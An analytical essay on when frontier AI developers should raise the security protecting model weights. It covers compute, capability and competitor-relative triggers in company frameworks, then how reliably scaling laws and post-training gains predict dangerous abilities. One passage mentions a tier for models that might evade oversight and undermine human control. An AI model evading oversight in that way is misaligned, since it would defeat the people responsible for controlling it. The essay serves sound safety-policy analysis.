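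The 2025 framework had left the security standard for Critical models blank, and ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, after the worrying test results. A developer can write such a standard without a model to test, so this part of the delay was avoidable.

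Some thresholds are met even later because they describe the effects of using a model. Google's threshold for SL3 is that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and that progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google can establish this only after its researchers have worked with the model for some time. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is met only after the company has made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months, during which a thief could take the weights.

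Developers can avoid some of this delay by counting expected effects. OpenAI's alternative definition, which it calls a leading indicator, is a research agent that outperforms humans. Anthropic's threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, provided automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. But Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and it admits that the threshold has been difficult to make measurable.

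Developers can also act early in other ways. OpenAI still promises to start preparing when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. According to its governance framework, it has also treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its capability thresholds to catch models that might reach the higher threshold before the next full assessment. These approaches let a developer act on weaker evidence, but in January it still has no test results for the new model and must rely on a forecast.

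### Rules that depend on other models

Frontier-relative triggers are instead based on how much a theft would add to what attackers can already get. Stealing a model gains them little if they can download a better one for free.

The exemption in the EU's code of practice applies this idea to public weights. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model qualifies only if it is "inferior" to a downloadable one, so equaling a public model is not enough. A model also doesn't qualify by being weaker than a competitor's secret model or one that the public can use only through an interface.

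The exemption does not specify any field of ability. Suppose the company builds a specialised model that is worse than a public model at programming, mathematics and languages but better at designing viruses. The specialised model would score lower on an average of general tests, yet a thief would gain a dangerous ability that no public model provides. It would be safer to grant the exemption only if the public model is at least as capable in every field that the developer's threat models cover.

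Google goes further than the EU. It may lower a recommended security level if a model is not meaningfully more capable than other publicly available models with weaker security. It can also judge a model's existing security adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with "similar capabilities or risk profiles". Neither clause requires the other models' weights to be public. Google could therefore apply less than SL3 security to a model that reaches its SL3 threshold if a competitor protects a similar model no better. It could do so even if nobody has stolen the competitor's weights.

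Comparison with other models matters even more below the main thresholds. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for models that might evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. Google recommends no RAND security level for that tier. It asks only whether security is adequate, and gives the security of similar models as one example of how to judge that.

OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment but attaches more conditions. It must first confirm rigorously that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

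Anthropic's current policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment if necessary.
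- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

All three can only raise Anthropic's protection. But neither of the first two commitments applies if a competitor has an equally capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic says it might still pause in that case, but does not promise to.

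In 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its own measures kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic now describes its previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", so a careless competitor's model could not lower Anthropic's standard. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's move away from this rule as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments on paper that it will not follow.

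Anthropic must still publish a comparison with its competitors when it considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution to that risk. If that justification plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

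### How much a careless competitor changes

The case for relative triggers is strongest when the weights of a better model are public. A company that moves to SL4 to guard a weaker model spends money and slows its researchers without keeping any dangerous ability away from attackers. The comparison is also fairly stable, because nobody can recall published weights. If the company can show in January that its planned model will be weaker in every relevant field, it can safely skip the more secure building.

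Even if a competitor has poor security, an attacker still has to steal its weights. As an invented example, suppose the company and one competitor have equally capable models, and that the theft of one is independent of the theft of the other. Over a year, the competitor's weights have a 30% chance of being stolen, while the company's have a 10% chance at SL3 and a 2% chance at SL4.

| Competitor's weights | Chance that attackers get at least one model, company at SL3 | Same, company at SL4 | Reduction |
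|---|---|---|---|
| No equivalent model exists | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Secret but poorly protected | 37% | 31.4% | 5.6 points |
| Free to download | 100% | 100% | None |

In the middle row, SL4 still provides 70% of the benefit it would have without the competitor. In general, the benefit shrinks by the competitor's chance of theft, so it disappears only when the competitor's weights are certain to be stolen. If the company instead relaxed its security until its own chance of theft was also 30%, the chance that attackers got at least one of the models would rise to 51%.

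The example leaves out the possibility that a thief who fails at the company may try the competitor next, which would make SL4 less useful than the table suggests. On the other hand, it also leaves out that several hostile groups might each want a copy, in which case the number that succeed matters.

Relative triggers can also lower standards across an industry. If every developer may match the security of similar models, the least careful developer sets the level for all of them. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits this decline, because two companies that both follow it cannot keep lowering their protections in response to each other. Google's wording allows equal protection. OpenAI warns of a race to the bottom, and Google writes that its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

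Developers also find it hard to compare their security with that of competitors, because companies do not publish their security levels. A developer that wants to relax its rules may be tempted to accept weak evidence that its competitors are no more secure. Outsiders could not easily check that conclusion, so OpenAI's promise to share information that validates the comparison is useful.

A company with the best model in the world has no comparable model to use as a reference, so a relative trigger can show that its model needs more protection than others, but not whether it needs SL3 or SL4. Yet stealing that model would add the most to what attackers can do. Anthropic's first commitment addresses this by returning to an absolute standard, but it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead and the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

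A capability threshold is the better basis for the security level, except for models that open-weight models already match in every dangerous field. A competitor's security is a good reason to improve one's own when it is stronger, since it shows that the measures are feasible, but a poor reason to relax when it is weaker. The company still needs compute triggers for planning, because they are the only triggers it can apply in January without predicting its model's abilities.

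| Trigger | When a developer can apply it | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Before training, if it can estimate post-training compute | Better training methods, distillation, and extra computing power at the time of use | Train a small model on a large one's outputs, or stop just below the line |
| Effective compute | As an estimate before training, and as a measurement once training is under way | Gains from post-training, and faster progress in one dangerous field than in others | Choose tests or weightings that produce a low figure |
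| Capability | Once there is a checkpoint or finished model to test, and for some thresholds only after months of use | Abilities that testers fail to bring out or do not think to test | Put little effort into testing, test late, or define the threshold narrowly |
| Frontier-relative | Before training if the model will clearly be weaker than public ones, otherwise after testing | Dangers that all leading models share, and the right level for the best model | Pick a poorly protected competitor, or a benchmark on which the model looks ordinary |

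## How well do scaling laws predict what a training run will produce?

In January the hypothetical company can only forecast whether its new model will reach a capability threshold. The usual tool is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates compute, data or model size to a model's error or test scores. Scaling laws predict a model's average error very well but are much less reliable for scores on particular tests. The abilities that matter most for security are among the hardest to forecast.

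### The power law for loss

Loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, can be converted into a probability. A loss of 1.80 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 16.5% (e^−1.80), taking a geometric average over all the tokens in the test. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute. A common form of the curve is:

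L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and E, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. No model can bring its loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss, aC^(−b), shrinks by the same proportion every time compute rises by a given factor.

To forecast the large model's loss, the company trains a few small models with the method it plans to use for the large one, fits this curve to their losses, and extends the curve to the large model's compute. In this invented example, the part of the loss above the floor halves each time compute rises a hundredfold, so b is about 0.15.

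| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor of 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.50 | 0.80 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| 10^24 | 1.90 | 0.20 |
| 10^26 (forecast) | 1.80 | 0.10 |

The three small runs together use about 1% of the compute of the planned run, so the company can afford them in January.

The forecast is fairly insensitive to small errors. If the company had measured 1.91 at 10^24 FLOP and not 1.90, it would have predicted 1.82, which is only about 1% higher. But the curve is so flat by then that a loss of 1.82 is what the original curve gives for a run with less than a third of the compute. (The simpler formula used earlier for effective compute had no floor, and with it a 1% error in loss amounted to only about 20% of compute.)

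Total compute is also not quite enough to determine the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used a version with separate terms for model size (N) and data (D):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Developers often train a small model on more data than this formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. As a result, two models trained with the same compute can have different losses.

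### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a private collection of computer code. It based the prediction only on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI reports that the prediction was accurate.

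OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's coding ability, measured by how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The forecast was based on models that used up to one-thousandth of the compute. The pass rate itself does not follow a simple curve, so OpenAI fitted a power law to the average of the logarithms of each problem's pass rate. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

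Extrapolation failed on other tasks. One, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time rather than by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail, but it got nearly everything right.

The HumanEval method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. This condition matters a great deal for security. Although a model with a thousandth of the compute can occasionally write a correct ten-line program by luck, even over many attempts it will probably never produce a working plan for a biological weapon.

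### From loss to test scores

On the invented curve, the company's last model, trained with a tenth of the compute, had a loss of about 1.84, and the new one should reach 1.80. The average probability the model gives the correct token would rise from about 15.9% to 16.5%. The company would need to know whether novices could use the new model to make a weapon, and it is unclear how it could work that out from these figures.

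The company can learn little of what it wants to know from the average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 in the test text concerns the handling of viruses, and that the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 1.0. That would be a large improvement in virology, but the average loss would fall by only 0.00001. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives this averaging as one of two reasons why loss is a poor guide to performance on individual tasks. The other is that no single family of curves fits every task, since scores on some tasks rise steadily with scale while others level off or fall.

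Researchers usually try to predict test scores in two steps. They forecast the loss from compute, then use earlier models to estimate the test score that goes with that loss. Meta did something similar for Llama 3 in 2024, forecasting the model's loss on the correct answers to a set of science questions and converting that loss into a score using its older Llama 2 models. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was only slightly too low.

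The second step needs earlier models that already show some of the ability. Suppose the company's last three models scored 25%, 26% and 29% on a four-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, where guessing gives 25%. A curve through those points could reach 33% or 60% for the new model, and the data would not rule out either.

The relationship between loss and abilities can also change when the pre-training data changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same pre-training loss had the same abilities even if they differed in size, architecture or training settings, as long as the pre-training data stayed the same. Developers change their data between generations, often because they want the next model to be better at something in particular. If a developer adds a large collection of biology papers, its old conversion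 from loss to biology scores may no longer hold.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On arithmetic, for example, GPT-3's accuracy stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then jumped. If dangerous abilities behave like this, testing small models would not reveal them in advance.

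Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come largely from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 50% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per part the figure is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Accuracy on each part improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

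This helps a forecaster, who can measure accuracy on each part and calculate the chance of getting them all right. It is less useful for choosing a security level. A computer exploit that almost works still fails, so the all-or-nothing score is closer to what the company needs to know. Small errors in the forecast for each part also grow when converted to a forecast for the whole task. If the company forecasts 90% per part and the model reaches 93%, its chance of getting all ten right is 48% rather than the forecast 35%. Real steps are also rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands one part of a laboratory procedure is likely to get related parts wrong too.

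Changing how a task is scored does not remove every sudden improvement, according to research cited in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025).

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict jumps in ability by fine-tuning small models on the relevant task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and with more data it appeared in weaker models still. They used this pattern to estimate when a model without the extra training would acquire the ability. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. The hypothetical company is planning a tenfold increase, so this method could not predict far enough ahead on its own, though it could be useful for a smaller increase.

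### Learning from other developers' models

Training a series of small models is expensive, and outsiders usually can't do it with a developer's private method. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used about 100 existing public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They looked for a few factors that could explain the models' scores on many tests. The most important factor explained about 80% of the variation, so a model that does well on one test generally does well on others. The researchers then related these factors to compute within each family of models, and used them to predict performance on harder tasks.

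A new model family may turn compute into ability more efficiently than older ones, and nobody knows by how much until there are models to test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that predictions based on a single family's compute would therefore underestimate future models. Post-training adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that post-training leads to large differences between models with similar training compute.

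The 80% figure is also of limited use for security. A general factor predicts average performance well, but the company is worried about one or two narrow abilities, which could easily lie in the other 20%. Similarly, Owen (2024) found that compute could predict the combined score on a large collection of language tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks.

### How often the predictions hold

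Lourie and colleagues checked how common well-behaved scaling is. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study whose authors had reported that test performance scales reliably, and looked at whether each task followed the expected curve:

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, and the other letters are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

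The choice of held-out text could also reverse a comparison between models. On a test of conversational question-answering, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner.

They then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed noticeably different trends. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. Another of the three, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in one set of models, but only because their losses were too similar. The trend was clearer in a set with a wider range of losses.

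The 39% figure is specific to one set of experiments, and a task that doesn't follow this curve might follow another. Hu and colleagues predicted accuracy better by training a neural network to extend a series of past results, without assuming any fixed curve. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped scaling law. Both averages are small, which suggests that many irregular tasks are still roughly predictable under good conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling* also cites work in which accuracy often followed simple power laws in compute when researchers controlled the training conditions.

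A developer is better placed than most academic researchers because it can hold its data and methods constant across its own small runs. But it would still have to show that the scaling law holds for the particular ability it is worried about. Lourie and colleagues recommend this check before relying on any such forecast, but the developer may have no way to do it for a dangerous ability that small models lack.

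### Forecasts of AI agents, and what happened

Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the scores of the best models, including when they act as agents that use tools over many steps. They compared six methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. Two methods predicted a test score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it to a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure was either the main factor behind a model's test scores, as in the work by Ruan and colleagues, or the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

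The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight).

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the test score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main factor in test scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate forecasts started from the release date, perhaps because the date reflects better methods as well as more compute. These forecasts describe what the leading model will probably be able to do by a given date, so a developer can't use them to predict what its own run will produce. The study also had few leading models to test on, and some of its test periods lasted only two months, whereas the company in January is looking 14 months ahead.

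The study then forecast scores for January 2026. The low forecasts assumed a simple scaffold and no extra computing power at the time of use, while the high ones used the best published results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the low forecast was 54% and the high forecast was 87%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the high forecast was about six points too high. The low forecast was about 23 points too low, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 77.2% in September 2025 with a simple scaffold that gave it two tools.

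Sonnet 4.5 was a reasoning model, which the low forecast did not account for. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because of reasoning models.

The forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, were 55% and 66%. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges when given ten attempts at each. Allowing ten attempts raises the score, but an attacker with stolen weights can make ten attempts too.

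Some of the study's other forecasts were too wide to help much with planning. RE-Bench tests whether a model can do AI research tasks, with a score of 1 for human experts. The best guess was that agents would reach that score in December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. If the company had decided to move to SL4 by the time AI could match its researchers, its deadline under this forecast could have been anywhere from immediately to eight years away.

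### A straight line that changed its slope

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into a single score for general ability, and found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The rate was 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning.

The recent trend has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI's trend line, based on data from the start of September 2026, gives a score of about 168 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a record and more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. That score is at the top of the interval and, because the line rises 14 points a year, puts the model about five months ahead of it.

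A forecaster who extended the trend for models without reasoning in September 2024 would have done far worse. The trend line stood at about 132.5 that month, and at 6 points a year it would have reached about 146 by November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 28 points higher than that, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the original GPT-4 (126) and GPT-5.2 Pro (155). Even afterwards, it was hard to determine when progress had sped up. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that the rate had risen from about 8 points a year to about 15.

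Scaling laws for a single method could not have predicted this change, because it came from a new method. Another new method could emerge in the 14 months between the company's January decision and the finished model.

The index also tracks released models, but the weights exist and need protection before release. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted in December that Anthropic had scored an unreleased model at 186.3 on an index called AECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A thief inside the company's network could have stolen that model before any public trend included it.

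A general score is also hard to translate into what a model can do in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

Most of this research concerns tests of general skills such as mathematics, reading and programming. The Cybench forecast comes closest to predicting a specific dangerous ability, but it predicts a score on practice challenges rather than how much damage an attacker could do. None of the studies above forecasts how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

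A model's ability to help with biology is especially hard to forecast with scaling laws. The most convincing tests compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, and developers are unlikely to repeat such a trial with dozens of small models to fit a curve. The small models would probably give no measurable help. A developer can use written tests of biology knowledge instead, but must then guess how the scores relate to real laboratory work.

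Cybersecurity has more data, but the trend there has still been hard to rely on. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into an index and found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend. If the company's model were that far ahead when finished in March, it would have the abilities the company had expected for October.

According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the British government estimates that AI cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, down from every eight. Over 14 months, capabilities would grow a little more than threefold at the slower rate and about elevenfold at the faster rate.

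These trends also depend on what the tests measure. Anthropic said that when it released Mythos Preview, no public test of writing exploits was hard enough to measure the model's full ability. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin was undecided on that question, but argued that there was no good test for the most worrying ability, finding serious unknown flaws in important software. He added that practical effects can jump hugely even when the trend on a graph is a straight line.

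### Planning for a range

A forecast is still useful in January if the company treats it as a range. Suppose a score of 70% on some test would indicate a need for SL4, and the forecast for the new model is 60%. If the typical error is 9.5 points, as it was for the Elo method with release dates, and errors follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching 70% is about 15%. The forecast would have to be 50% or lower to bring the chance down to about 2%. Both estimates assume that the test measures the danger and that no new training method arrives in the meantime.

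A 15% chance easily justifies choosing a building and machines that could support SL4 later, but it may not justify imposing every SL4 restriction on staff straight away.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the best, uses forecasts partly for this kind of planning. A developer would estimate how much compute it would take to cross its thresholds and discuss the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. The template also uses forecasts for a more demanding purpose. Before training a larger version of a leading model, the developer would have to argue that the next step will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections, and a third party would have to approve the argument. The evidence would include scaling laws, test results and records of the model's behaviour.

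A scaling-law forecast could work for a small step. If the company trained a model with twice the compute of one it had already tested thoroughly, using the same data and post-training, it would not have to extrapolate far. The case is stronger still for a model that is weaker overall than one that has already passed the tests, and METR accepts such comparisons in some cases. But the planned run would use ten times the compute, probably with new data and methods, and no published scaling law is accurate enough to show in advance that such a model will be safe to keep at SL3.

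## How much ability can be added after the base model is trained?

Scaling-law forecasts mostly concern the base model, which the hypothetical company will have in December. Nobody will use that model without changes. The company will spend three more months on post-training and then add tools and a scaffold, and others may keep finding better ways to use the weights for years.

Unless it is too high, a forecast of the base model's ability gives the minimum that someone with the weights could get from the model. Most later work makes the model better at something. Fine-tuning for one task can make it worse at another, but anyone who has kept the original weights can still use them. To choose between SL3 and SL4, the company also has to estimate how much ability someone could add.

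### From fine-tuning to longer inference

Fine-tuning on well-prepared data can make up for a large difference in model size. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM on science papers, which they had cleaned without removing the mathematical symbols that standard cleaning often strips out. A fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters did better on a hard mathematics test than the original with 540 billion.

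In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model works through problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. Training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, and the model gradually gets better at breaking problems into steps and correcting its own mistakes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that some of the gain comes from abilities the model already had. On this account, post-training improves the notes the model writes for itself, and its later steps can build on them. The notes can also carry an early mistake into those later steps. If the account is right, a base model has abilities that its test scores don't show.

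Tools make up for particular weaknesses. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use five tools, including a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a translator. It outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, but it did not get significantly better at translation. Tools can also let a model do things that it could not do by writing text alone. Researchers connected GPT-4 to web search and laboratory robots, and the system synthesised several chemicals.

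A simple scaffold is software that runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. More elaborate scaffolds store notes, divide the work among copies of the model, or search through alternative plans. GPT-3.5 with LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions and learns from failed ones, did better on the HumanEval programming test than GPT-4 with basic prompting.

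Repeated sampling means giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 40% for ten attempts and 99.4% for 100. Repeated sampling only helps someone who can recognise the successful attempt. A hacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but a novice weapons maker has no such easy way to check. Developers can partly make up for this by submitting the most common answer, or by training a second model, called a verifier, to rate the attempts.

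Longer inference gives the model more tokens for a single attempt, so it can try more approaches and check more of its work. When the text is too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold can replace the earlier part with a summary.

### Measuring the gains in training compute

It is hard to compare a better score in mathematics with a better score in programming. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted both into training compute and introduced the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

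1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score with the improvement added.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that the model would have needed to reach the higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first: CEG = C′/C.

One example concerns verifiers for mathematics. An older kind of verifier learned only from whether the final answer was right, while a newer kind learned from people's judgements of every step. A model scored about 52% with the older verifier and 60% with the newer one. A model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute scored 72% with the older verifier, 20 points more than the smaller model. If the score rises by the same amount every time compute rises by the same factor, a gain of 8 points would take 200^(8/20), or about 8 times as much compute. The newer verifier's compute-equivalent gain (CEG)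 is therefore about 8.

Training that verifier took about 0.001% as much compute as pre-training. That figure excludes the work of the people who labeled 800,000 reasoning steps, which probably took thousands of hours.

Davidson and colleagues sorted the improvements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
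|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

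Most of the improvements studied had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, meaning that they helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and many were above 20. Each usually took a one-time amount of compute equal to less than 1% of that used in training. The hypothetical company's new model will use ten times as much training compute as its last one, so a single good improvement after training could matter as much, on some tasks, as the step from one model to the next.

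These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues based them on other researchers' papers, which may have used tests that favored the new method, rather than on their own experiments. A CEG can also be high because extra training compute does little for a particular test, which makes any improvement look enormous by comparison. One of their formulas gave a CEG of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics test, and they considered some of these estimates implausibly high. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was smaller when they recalculated it with newer models. The measure cannot be applied to a system such as the chemistry robot, because no amount of training would let a model operate laboratory equipment without added tools.

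### Why the gains do not multiply

Multiplying the five figures in the table gives 20 × 9 × 10 × 26 × 10, or 468,000. If the gains all multiplied this way, the company's model would perform like one trained with about 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP, which is absurd.

Different improvements often correct the same mistakes, so their gains may not add up. Suppose a model fails 40 out of 100 tasks, and a verifier and a better scaffold would each fix 20 of those failures. Together they could fix anywhere from 20 to all 40, depending on how much their fixes overlap. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which compares scaffolds built by different AI models, found that the best scaffolds repaired overlapping but not identical sets of errors.

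The gains were also measured on different tasks. A calculator helps with arithmetic and a mathematics verifier helps with mathematics, but neither necessarily helps find software flaws.

Six successive additions to AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, together raised the share of problems solved by a model with about a billion parameters from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six lowered the score slightly. A smaller model, with 300 million parameters, solved 7.5% with all six additions, a little more than the larger model solved with none. The larger model had taken about six times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the whole package was a little over 6.

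Improvements can also depend on each other. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents on the CORE-Bench test, concludes that the effects of model and scaffold cannot be cleanly separated, because the scaffold limits which solutions are possible and the model determines how well it uses them. Combined improvements could therefore add more ability than their separate effects suggest. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining improvements, but they had too few studies of combinations to measure the effect.

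Forecasting future gains takes even more guesswork. The company would need to know how quickly the best combination improves from year to year, a question Davidson and colleagues left to future research. Over the 14 months from January to the finished model, the combined gain would grow 3.6-fold if it tripled every year, and almost 15-fold if it rose tenfold every year. No good evidence supports choosing either rate, or assuming that the rate stays constant.

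### How much reasoning training added

Reasoning training has probably been the largest improvement since the 2023 study. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated its effect in August 2025. It fitted a curve to the compute and test scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used the curve to estimate how much pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On a test of advanced science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about 10, which matches the tenfold saving that helps explain GPT-5.

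The reasoning models most likely needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. That is little compute for the ability it added, though it may be much more than the 1% that was typical in 2023.

The gains were also unusually broad. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did much better at mathematics, but little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction. One likely reason is that a computer can check mathematical answers, which makes mathematics easier to train on. If so, the company should expect reasoning training to improve its model's hacking more than its advice on laboratory work.

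The estimates are uncertain partly because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

### Is the gain from training or from longer thinking?

A reasoning model also writes far more before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from using more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI tried to separate this effect from the effect of training by using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. About half of the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with extended thinking off, so Epoch AI attributed that half to training and the rest to longer thinking.

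In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used the same data but split the gains differently between training and longer reasoning. Because the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one even with extended thinking off, Ord plotted scores against the number of tokens to compare the models at equal length. On MATH level 5, a mathematics test, training alone added 6 percentage points. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on advanced science questions and 92% on a harder mathematics test.

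The comparison at equal length is fairer, but it covers only one pair of models. The split also understates the effect of training, because the model had to learn to use such long reasoning well. Without that training, the older model probably would not have gained 28 points just by writing more.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a rise in computing power per task can be misleading. AI models now take on larger tasks, which require more tokens just as they take a person more hours. The paper argues that the better measure is a model's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on a rise in that fraction, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

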